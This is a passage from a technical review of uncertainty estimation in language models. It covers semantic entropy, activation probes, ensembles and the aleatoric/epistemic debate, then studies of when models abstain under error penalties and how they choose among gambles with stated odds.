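A more serious failure occurs when the model repeats the same mistake. In an example from *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B wrote three programs based on the same misreading of the task, so their semantic entropy was zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) attributes this failure to calculating entropy from the model's own probabilities, which measure how likely an answer is compared with the model's other answers, not how likely the answer is to be true.

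Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, whatever the cause. A model that wavers between two rivers because it doesn't know the answer can score 0.97 bits, as does a model that calls a coin toss "heads" three times and "tails" twice. *Semantic Energy* therefore goes too far when it concludes that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty.

### Probes on activations

To build a probe, a researcher collects a model's answers to many questions, labels each one right or wrong, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the model's activations. For a new question, the probe uses the activations from a single pass to estimate the probability that the answer is wrong.

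*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compares a probe with semantic entropy and P(True) on TriviaQA, a set of factual trivia questions. P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The table shows the AUROC for four small open models.

| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
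|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The advantage was less consistent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Combining activations with the probability of the chosen option raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, but made no significant difference for Ministral-8B. Dakhmouche and colleagues also modeled how each layer's activations follow from the previous layer's, but this more elaborate method did barely better than a probe on the raw activations.

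*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) compares four places to measure a model's uncertainty, from the inside out: the updates that individual components write, the hidden states that add up those updates, the token probabilities computed from the hidden states, and the meanings of the answers. Each step discards information. For example, many different hidden states give the same token probabilities. Measurements at a later stage therefore cannot recover everything present at an earlier one.

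Liang and colleagues then trained a probe at each stage, adding features from that stage to those from all the later ones. The meaning features came from the model's main answer and 20 samples. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probes had these AUROCs:

| Innermost features used | TriviaQA | PopQA (factual questions) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |
| Hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
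| Token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |

Using hidden states gave real but small gains, and smaller ones for the two other models. With 20 samples and labelled data, a researcher can get most of what these probes find from the answers alone. The hidden states helped most with confident errors, where semantic entropy is weakest. Liang and colleagues also tested one established estimator at each stage. None beat the probe trained at that stage, though semantic entropy came close.

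Probes need labelled answers, and a probe may learn whatever correlates with errors in its training questions, such as topic difficulty. The labels also record only whether an answer was wrong, so they don't train the probe to distinguish a wrong guess about a coin toss from an error caused by missing knowledge. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Showing that requires an experiment that alters the activations, such as the steering experiment that links confidence to abstention.

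### Signals that change rank

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 estimators on four tasks and three open models, and found none that was reliable across all of them. All six families of estimators beat chance on short questions about Wikipedia, but they did much worse at detecting answers that went beyond a supplied document. On that task, with Llama-2-13B, the best predictor was response length, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best uncertainty estimator.

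An estimator's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another. For a given model, the average rank agreement between tasks was 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Estimators that measure how far an answer's activations lie from a reference set often ranked near the bottom. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a false answer may look typical because it comes from the same model as the true ones. The three models date from 2023, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

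### Sensitivity to the weights

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, estimated epistemic uncertainty from a single model by estimating how much an answer's probability would change if the weights were slightly different. Many settings of the weights could fit the training data about equally well. If these settings give an answer very different probabilities, the data do not determine the answer.

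Let p be the probability the model gives an answer, and let g be its gradient, a list of how fast p changes as each weight changes. For a small change Δ in the weights, p changes by about g·Δ. The epistemic estimate is the variance of p across plausible settings of the weights, which is about gᵀCg, where C is the covariance matrix that describes how the weights could plausibly vary. For a large language model, C is practically impossible to compute. Grünefeld and colleagues assume that every weight varies equally and independently, which reduces the estimate to the squared length of g, up to an unknown constant. They use p(1 − p) as the aleatoric estimate. For longer answers, they average over the tokens. Computing both estimates takes one forward and one backward pass, and was 46 to 107 times faster than the methods they compared.

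The assumption about C is drastic, but the alternatives are also biased. Developers seldom release a model's training data, so researchers usually have to estimate C from other text. In a test with a classifier of newsgroup posts, estimates of C based on one topic understated the uncertainty on that topic. Rankings of the test posts were more accurate under the crude assumption than with any of those estimates.

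The approximation also overestimates the aleatoric part. It uses p(1 − p), which is the whole variance of a single draw, and for the unknown urn only two thirds of that variance is aleatoric. The aleatoric estimate therefore already includes epistemic uncertainty, and adding the gradient term counts it twice.

Grünefeld and colleagues checked their epistemic estimate on small classifiers, for which they could sample plausible weights directly. The rank correlation between their estimate and the one from sampled weights ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. They then tested whether the estimates could predict wrong answers from four language models on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The table gives the average AUROC, which had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.09 across models and resampled data.

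| Signal | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric part, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic part, squared gradient | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both parts combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The combined estimate did best on TruthfulQA, but 0.63 is still a weak signal, and most of it comes from p(1 − p), which needs no gradient. The epistemic part was near chance on TriviaQA. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that factual errors need not involve disagreement between weights, since a model can be as settled on wrong facts as on right ones. They consider the estimates too variable to use on individual answers. The scores also can't be compared between models because of the unknown constant. A classifier trained on three of the models did no better than chance on the fourth.

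Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 on TriviaQA here but 0.79 to 0.84 in the tests by Dakhmouche and colleagues. The two studies used mostly different models and may have judged correctness differently, so AUROCs can be compared only within a study.

### Why one model's epistemic term is zero

The textbook way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty compares several plausible models. It takes the entropy of their average prediction as the total. The average of their separate entropies counts as aleatoric, and the rest, called the mutual information between the answer and the weights, counts as epistemic:

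total entropy = average entropy of the models + mutual information

Suppose two models predict a yes-or-no answer. If both give 50% to yes, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but each model assigns a high probability to one answer and they disagree, so most of the total uncertainty is epistemic. With only one model, the average prediction is that model's prediction, so the mutual information is zero whatever it predicts. The entropies below use natural logarithms.

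| Models and their predictions | Total | Counted as aleatoric | Counted as epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Two models, 90% and 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| One model, 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The last row shows a single deployed model. Its 50% on the river question counts entirely as chance because there is no other model to compare it with, regardless of what it has learned about the river. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the mutual information as fundamentally Bayesian because the formula requires the weights to be random, not fixed. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), nobody has a practical way to estimate this term for models as large as language models.

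The zero comes from the formula and doesn't show that the model lacks information about its own ignorance. In the π experiment of Johnson and colleagues, a single transformer's ignorance showed in how much its predictions changed after it saw an answer. The entropy of one prediction doesn't measure that change.

### Disagreement in an ensemble

The direct remedy is an ensemble. Ensembles can also serve as a training device, but here the question is what their disagreement measures.

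Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reported that disagreement between separately trained networks collapses as the networks grow. Kirsch's possible explanation is that a large network already acts as an ensemble of smaller ones. Averaging their predictions would cancel much of their disagreement inside the network, so separately trained networks would end up close together. For example, averaging ten independent predictors cuts the variance to a tenth.

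*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* proves that, for simple models that use random features and have more parameters than the data require, a large ensemble behaves like one larger model. The variance among the ensemble's members then measures how much extra capacity would change the predictions, rather than uncertainty in the usual sense.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how fast disagreement shrinks in language models, using mostly pairs of open models and a family of small models they trained themselves. They split a model's avoidable loss, meaning its loss in excess of a perfect forecaster's, into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part is the improvement from pooling the ensemble members' predictions, which is zero if they all agree. The invisible part is the avoidable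 loss that remains after pooling, including every mistake the members share.

For example, suppose an urn is 90% red, and one model puts red at 70% and another at 30%. Their average avoidable loss is 0.455. Pooling them gives 50%, with an avoidable loss of 0.368. The models' disagreement therefore accounts for 0.087 of the average loss, less than a fifth. If both models had put red at 50%, it would have accounted for none of the loss.

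Disagreement shrank slowly as models grew, in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20. A model with ten times as many parameters has about 17% to 37% less disagreement. The invisible part shrank faster in every family, by about 32% to 53% for the same increase in size. This supports Kirsch's finding that disagreement falls with size, but disagreement also accounts for a growing share of what models get wrong as they grow.

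The growth in the share is less certain than the drop in disagreement. To calculate the share, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to estimate the unavoidable loss on natural text, which nobody knows. Under some estimates, the share grows only slightly.

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, but cheaper methods lose much of the disagreement between models. According to the fitted law, models that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than independently trained models, and models that separate with only a tenth of training left disagree about 82% less. LoRA, a still cheaper method, keeps one finished model and trains several small sets of additional weights. Pairs made this way had a quarter to half as much disagreement as fully trained pairs that branched from the same late point.

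Another way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to compare existing models of similar size. *Uncovering Confident Failures* measures it as the gap between how similar one model's answers are to each other and how similar they are to other models' answers. This can expose an error that one model repeats with confidence, but not an error that all the models learned from the same sources.

### Whether two kinds are enough

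Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unworkable for chatbots and agents. They first show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Suppose a bettor knows that an urn is either all red or all black. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among plausible hypotheses would say the bettor's is at its maximum, since the two hypotheses disagree completely. Others define it by how many hypotheses remain plausible, and would say it is close to zero because only two are left. Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict in a similar way. If a researcher fits a straight line to curved data, the remaining error is irreducible for straight lines, but a better type of model would remove it.

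They also argue that the estimates are hard to separate in practice. In experiments they cite, aleatoric and epistemic estimates for image classifiers had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so they carried nearly the same information. This is good evidence against current estimators but weaker evidence against the distinction itself, since the two urns have the same total uncertainty but differ in epistemic uncertainty.

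Their objection based on conversation is harder to answer. A user asks when the first *Harry Potter* film came out without naming a country. Given only that question, the uncertainty can't be reduced, so it looks aleatoric. But a chatbot can ask which country the user means, so it also looks epistemic. If the user doesn't reply, it looks aleatoric again. Kirchhof and colleagues side with engineers who say the labels reflect the modeller's choice of which uncertainties to reduce. They accept that the terms are still useful in training, especially for choosing which data to collect, if researchers define them.

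The reply from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, is to define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment could reduce. The experiment might be a question to the user, a search or a change to the prompt. Its value is the expected drop in entropy:

expected drop = entropy of the answer now − average entropy after the experiment

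This has the same form as the textbook formula, but uses new context instead of different weights. Suppose a model is split evenly between two answers to each of three questions. One question is about a film's release date, and the model knows the release dates but not which country the user means.

| Question | Drop from asking the user | Drop from looking it up |
|---|---|---|
| Will this fair coin land heads? | 0 bits | 0 bits |
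| Which river is longer? | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| When did the film come out? | 1 bit | 0 bits |

All three questions start with an entropy of 1 bit, but each calls for a different action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise earlier work that measured how much entropy fell when an unclear question was clarified and labelled that uncertainty aleatoric, even though the method was meant to reduce it. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* uses the same label.

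The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that the boundary depends on which experiments are available, and Kirchhof and colleagues want agents to ask questions and search. The objection counts against any method that reports a pair of numbers without stating what could reduce either one. But it is still necessary to know whether a question or a search would help, or whether nothing would.

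Agents add sources of uncertainty that lie outside the model. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that tools can be noisy and environments can change, and that examining the model cannot measure this uncertainty. They also show that confidence can be calibrated at every step of a task but not for the task as a whole. If an agent is 90% confident at each of ten steps and each step succeeds 90% of the time, its confidence is calibrated at every step. But the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time if the errors are independent, and 90% of the time if they all fall in the same runs.

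## Answering or abstaining when errors are costly

An uncertainty signal is useful only if it affects what a system does. The simplest response to it is to abstain. Whether a model should abstain depends on how likely its answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### The break-even confidence

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0. If the answer is right with probability c, answering is worth on average

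c × 1 − (1 − c) × L = c(1 + L) − L

Answering therefore pays only if c is at least L/(1 + L), the break-even confidence.

| Penalty L | Break-even confidence | Average score for answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 91% | −1.2 |
| 100 | 99% | −19.2 |

The break-even point climbs quickly and then flattens. Under heavy penalties, a model needs a confidence signal fine enough to tell 91% from 99%.

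Test designers can set the break-even point at a 75% chance of being right in several ways. If a right answer earns 1 point, they can take away 3 points for a wrong answer and give 0 for abstaining, or give 0 for a wrong answer and 0.75 for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 0.25 for a right answer, −0.75 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model that maximises expected utility answers the same questions under all three versions. As that paper cautions, the score gives a model a reason to use its true probability of success but doesn't supply that probability.

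The rule depends only on c, so it gives the same decision for a coin toss and the question about two obscure rivers if the model is at 50% on both. But if abstaining means consulting an atlas, the model can learn the answer about the rivers but not the result of the toss. If a lookup deducts 0.1 points and always gives the right answer about the rivers, it yields 0.9 points on that question but loses 0.1 points on the coin toss. A hospital can use the same arithmetic to decide which radiology scores to pass to a doctor who may know more than the program. Most tests of language models ignore whether a lookup would help because they give abstention a fixed value.

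### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks set L to 0. The break-even confidence is then 0%, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this causes much of the confident guessing that remains after training. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

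Suppose two models answer the same 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 30, the first abstains and the second guesses, getting 6 right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the second model scores 76 and the first scores 70. If each error loses a point, the second model's 24 mistakes lower its score to 52, while the first still scores 70. Kalai and colleagues proved that under right-or-wrong grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric that may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with invented details.

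They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions of mainstream benchmarks, along with the matching penalty. If the threshold stays hidden, no single model can be best at every penalty, because a cautious model wins when errors are expensive and a bold one when they are cheap. (One of their examples gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%. Their own formula gives 3.)

The proof covers test scores. Extending it to the behaviour of finished models is plausible, since developers compete on these benchmarks, but that step is argued without an experiment. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows the incentive affecting a small model trained on school maths problems, which kept answering whenever the penalty for errors was below break-even. Grading explains only why guessing persists. Kalai and colleagues trace the first errors to the original training on text. For example, if 20% of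 the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a factual test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, rewards right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and has no penalty for declining. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore equals the reward for a right one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

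The firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate. Of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave these figures for three rivals:

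| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Leading models released within a few months of each other differ this much, so strong language models don't inevitably guess often.

A model can get a low guessing rate by declining nearly every question. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 was near the top of the index in that ranking, with a score of 43 and 67% of questions answered correctly. If the index is the share right minus the share wrong, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrong and declined about 9%, so it guessed on roughly 73% of the questions it did not get right.

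A high guessing rate also doesn't prove that a model ignores the rule. A model that is 60% sure of every answer should answer everything when the penalty is 1, and its guessing rate would be 100%. Testing whether a model takes the cost of errors into account requires changing that cost and checking whether the model's choices change.

### Raising the penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test called RiskEval in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* The prompt told the model that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost L points and "ABSTAIN" earned 0, and asked it to give its confidence as a number. L ranged from 0.1 to 100, and the prompt never mentioned the break-even confidence.

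The ten models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n, DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without a written chain of thought, and Qwen3-Next-Thinking. Wang and colleagues gave them all of GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 128 questions each from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

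The abstention rate stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose, and Wang and colleagues report that the models almost never abstained, even when the rule called for abstaining on most questions. Stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is true. But the models kept answering when their stated confidence was well below break-even, and their scores collapsed.

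Wang and colleagues then made the decision for the model by comparing its stated confidence with L/(1 + L). The table shows results for three of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. They divided each score by 1 + L so that heavy penalties would not dominate the average. With L = 10, a right answer therefore earns 0.09 and a wrong one loses 0.91.

| Model and question set | Average confidence | Calibration error | Choices that fit the rule | Model's own score | Score with the rule applied |
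|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Humanity's Last Exam | 67% | 58 points | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano, Humanity's Last Exam | 51% | 48 points | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking, Humanity's Last Exam | 94% | 82 points | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA Diamond | 86% | 9 points | 16% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano, GPQA Diamond | 68% | 9 points | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |
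| Qwen3-Next-Thinking, GPQA Diamond | 92% | 24 points | 21% | −0.262 | −0.030 |

Applying the rule externally removed most of GPT-5-mini's loss on Humanity's Last Exam. But all ten models still scored below 0 on that set, which is worse than abstaining on every question, because their confidence was too inflated to identify which answers to keep. Qwen3-Next-Thinking's main failure was high confidence in wrong answers. Its average confidence was 94%, above the break-even point for a penalty of 10, so its decisions to answer were often consistent with its stated confidence.

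GPQA Diamond gives better evidence that models have useful confidence but don't act on it. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence there was off by only 9 points on average and was usually far below the 91% it needed to justify answering, yet only one choice in 200 followed the rule. On GSM8K there was little to gain from the rule, because most of the models were nearly always right. The rule made GPT-5-nano slightly worse there, because the model understated its confidence.

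Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough. This made almost no difference, and they concluded that the tendency to answer was too ingrained for simple prompting to change. Their prompt may have contributed, though. It described the model as a "careful expert test-taker" and included a request for its best answer, both of which encourage answering, and the added instruction still gave no confidence threshold.

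Six of the ten models are small or cheaper versions of larger ones, and all ten date from 2025. With 128 questions, an abstention rate has a margin of error of up to about 9 percentage points, so a modest response to the penalty could have gone undetected on two of the three sets.

### Changing confidence from inside

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). In a four-phase experiment, they tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Qwen 80B on 1,000 short factual questions, each with four options. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the wrong options included "Golden Gate".

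In the first, the models had to choose an option and could not abstain. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, calibrated by rescaling it on 1,000 other questions. They also asked the models to rate their confidence in words, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o then abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it abstained on, and at 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty or any other factor the researchers tested, but alone it explained less than half of the variation in abstention.

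GPT-4o was not especially good at choosing when to abstain. Without the fifth option it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong, and with it 300 right and 134 wrong. It gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The third phase intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, the kind of test needed to show that a model uses the information a probe finds. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's, then added or subtracted this difference at various strengths while the model answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without intervention, 66.5% at the strongest setting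 toward low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting toward high confidence.

This shows that something in the activations controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the model is estimating whether it is right. Because the researchers selected questions by how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining, the difference added to the activations may reflect a general tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real ones. But the model picks the most probable option, so that shift is nearly the same as the outcome it is supposed to explain. The accuracy of the answers Gemma did give changed only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

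The first-phase confidence avoids this problem because the researchers measured it before the models could abstain, but this evidence is only correlational. Verbal confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for the probability of the chosen option, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Models therefore seem to abstain partly based on a self-assessment that is separate from their predictive distribution and not very accurate.

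In the fourth phase, the prompt gave the model a threshold from 0% to 100% and told it to rate its confidence silently, answer if its confidence was above the threshold, and otherwise choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing model for help. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold and its earlier confidence influenced its choices about equally. But it was far more cautious than instructed. At a confidence of 80%, the fitted model predicted an even chance of abstaining when the threshold was only 46%, rather than the 80% implied by the instruction. DeepSeek's model also weighed confidence and threshold about equally, as the rule requires, while Gemma gave its confidence too little weight.

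The findings describe how models abstain once a prompt has got them to do so, but two choices of method made the results look more general. The researchers dropped Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase, although RiskEval found the same behaviour in most of its models. The original threshold prompt barely affected Gemma, so they generated 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold.

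None of the models wrote reasoning before responding. The experiments therefore provide evidence that confidence-related activations influence abstention in one model, and that an instructed threshold changes abstention in four. They don't show that a model will set a suitable threshold when it is told only the costs.

### From a penalty to a threshold

To follow the rule in RiskEval, a model has to estimate its chance of being right, turn the penalty into a break-even confidence, and compare the two. Kumaran's fourth phase gave the model the break-even confidence. The results would be consistent if models can apply a break-even confidence they are given but don't work one out from the stakes.

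If the models did miss a step, they probably never attempted the calculation, rather than getting it wrong. Dividing 10 by 11 is easier than the school maths problems that most of the RiskEval models solved almost without error. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the two experiments used different models, prompts and kinds of questions.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, found that models respond to stakes described in words. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium sorted sentences into two classes, such as positive and negative, and some prompts said that one answer carried a high risk. GPT-5 gave the risky answer less readily in all three tasks, and the other two models did so in most comparisons. They measured the shift as a change in how much evidence a model requires before it gives an answer, and GPT-5's shift was always more than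 0.6 standard deviations.

For example, if a model wrongly gives the risky answer 16% of the time and wrongly withholds it 16% of the time, a shift of 0.6 would change those rates to about 5% and 34%. The models could not abstain, and the prompts gave no numerical costs, so the experiment shows that stakes change choices in the right direction but not whether the change is large enough.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) examined the effects of a confidence threshold and the wording around it separately. It tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. The prompt told the model to abstain below a stated confidence and gave abstention the matching score, for example 0.75 points for a threshold of 75%. Half of the prompts also had a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average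 abstention rate.

| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reply line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The reply line raised abstention by about 70 points, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% did not raise it. On average, for 13.5% of the questions, a model declined at one threshold and answered at a stricter one, which no fixed estimate of its chance of being right can justify. Other wording changes at the 75% threshold gave average abstention rates from 9% to 55%. Since small changes in wording matter this much, the flat abstention in RiskEval could be due in good part to its prompt. High abstention in another study could also come from the prompt rather than from the model weighing costs.

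Moon then gave the models their own earlier answers, the probability that each was correct, and the threshold, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt described the choice abstractly, without a question or an answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did use the stated numbers, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge for themselves whether their answers were correct, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

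Applying a stated threshold isn't a general ability either, though it seems more common in larger models. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026 abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but that all four still scored worse at thresholds of 75% and 90% than they would have by abstaining on every question. These results fit Kumaran's better than RiskEval's, because the models responded to the threshold but didn't come close to following it.

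The size of the penalty can also seem not to matter when a test barely varies the confidence needed to justify answering. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gives 4 points for a right answer and deducts 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one, on multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed. Moon reports that an instruction to abstain has more effect than the size of the penalty. But with a reward of 4, the break-even confidence is the penalty divided by the penalty plus 4, or 11%, 20% and 33% for the three penalties. A model that followed this rule perfectly would change its decision only on questions where its confidence was between 11% and 33%.

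If models don't apply the rule, a program can apply it for them, as Wang and colleagues did, but its decisions depend entirely on the confidence estimates it receives. Moon's program used each model's P(True), recalibrated on the test questions themselves. At a threshold of 50%, it answered 46% of the questions, got 71% of those right, and outscored the prompt with the reply line for all 12 versions. At 75%, its advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. When Moon calibrated the program on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, it answered 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than abstaining on every question would have.

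## Choices when the odds are stated

A model that answers when it should abstain may have a poor estimate of its chance of being right, or it may have a good estimate and fail to use it. Bets with stated odds separate these failures because the model doesn't have to estimate the probabilities. If a prompt offers either $9 for certain or a 50% chance of $20, a bad choice can't come from the model misjudging its own uncertainty. Such bets therefore serve as a control for bets with unknown odds. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first even when the prompt gives the odds, its strange choices about an urn with unknown contents are weak evidence about how it handles ambiguity.

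### Three measurements from one coin toss

A coin toss that pays $20 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value, or average payoff, of $10. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as the toss. Researchers estimate it by offering a range of sure amounts and finding where the chooser switches from the toss to the money. A risk-neutral chooser switches at $10. One who switches at $9 is risk averse, and the 10% shortfall from the expected value is the risk premium. Expected utility theory allows risk aversion if each extra dollar matters less to the chooser than the last, so risk aversion isn't an error in itself.

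Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose heads pays $20 and tails now costs $10. Someone who multiplies losses by a factor λ values the toss at ½ × 20 − ½ × λ × 10, which is negative if λ is above 2. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, cite 2.25 as the classic estimate of λ for people and 1.96 from a recent meta-analysis. A person with a λ of 2.25 would reject this bet even though it is worth $5 on average, while a person with a λ of 1.96 would only just accept it.

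Probability weighting means acting as though a probability were larger or smaller than it is. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, use a standard formula:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If the probability-weighting parameter γ is 1, the chooser uses the true probabilities. If it is 0.79, an estimate for people, a 50% chance counts as about 48% and a 10% chance as about 15%. This matters little for a coin toss but a lot for lottery tickets and insurance.

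The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky combined all three measurements in prospect theory in 1979. They also tested whether people's choices depend on how a question describes the outcomes. Bini, Cong and colleagues gave language models one of these tests in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026). In one version, a person gets $1,000 and then chooses between $500 more for sure and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the other, the person gets $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer a total of $1,500 for sure or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, yet most people take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second.

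A risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either option in a question like this, because both have the same expected value, so its answer may reflect only how it breaks ties. The same is true of the probability-weighting question in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, which offers $5 for sure or a 0.1% chance of $5,000.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues tested 20 models and 360 Americans on three pairs of gambles, in which one option usually has a clearly higher average payoff.

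| Option A | Average | Option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | $33.00 | 34% chance of $96 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,500 for sure | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | $0.70 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.80 |

Each pair also appeared as losses of the same size. The researchers swapped the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a brief mathematical one. They asked each model every question ten times and compared its choices with those of an ideal chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff.

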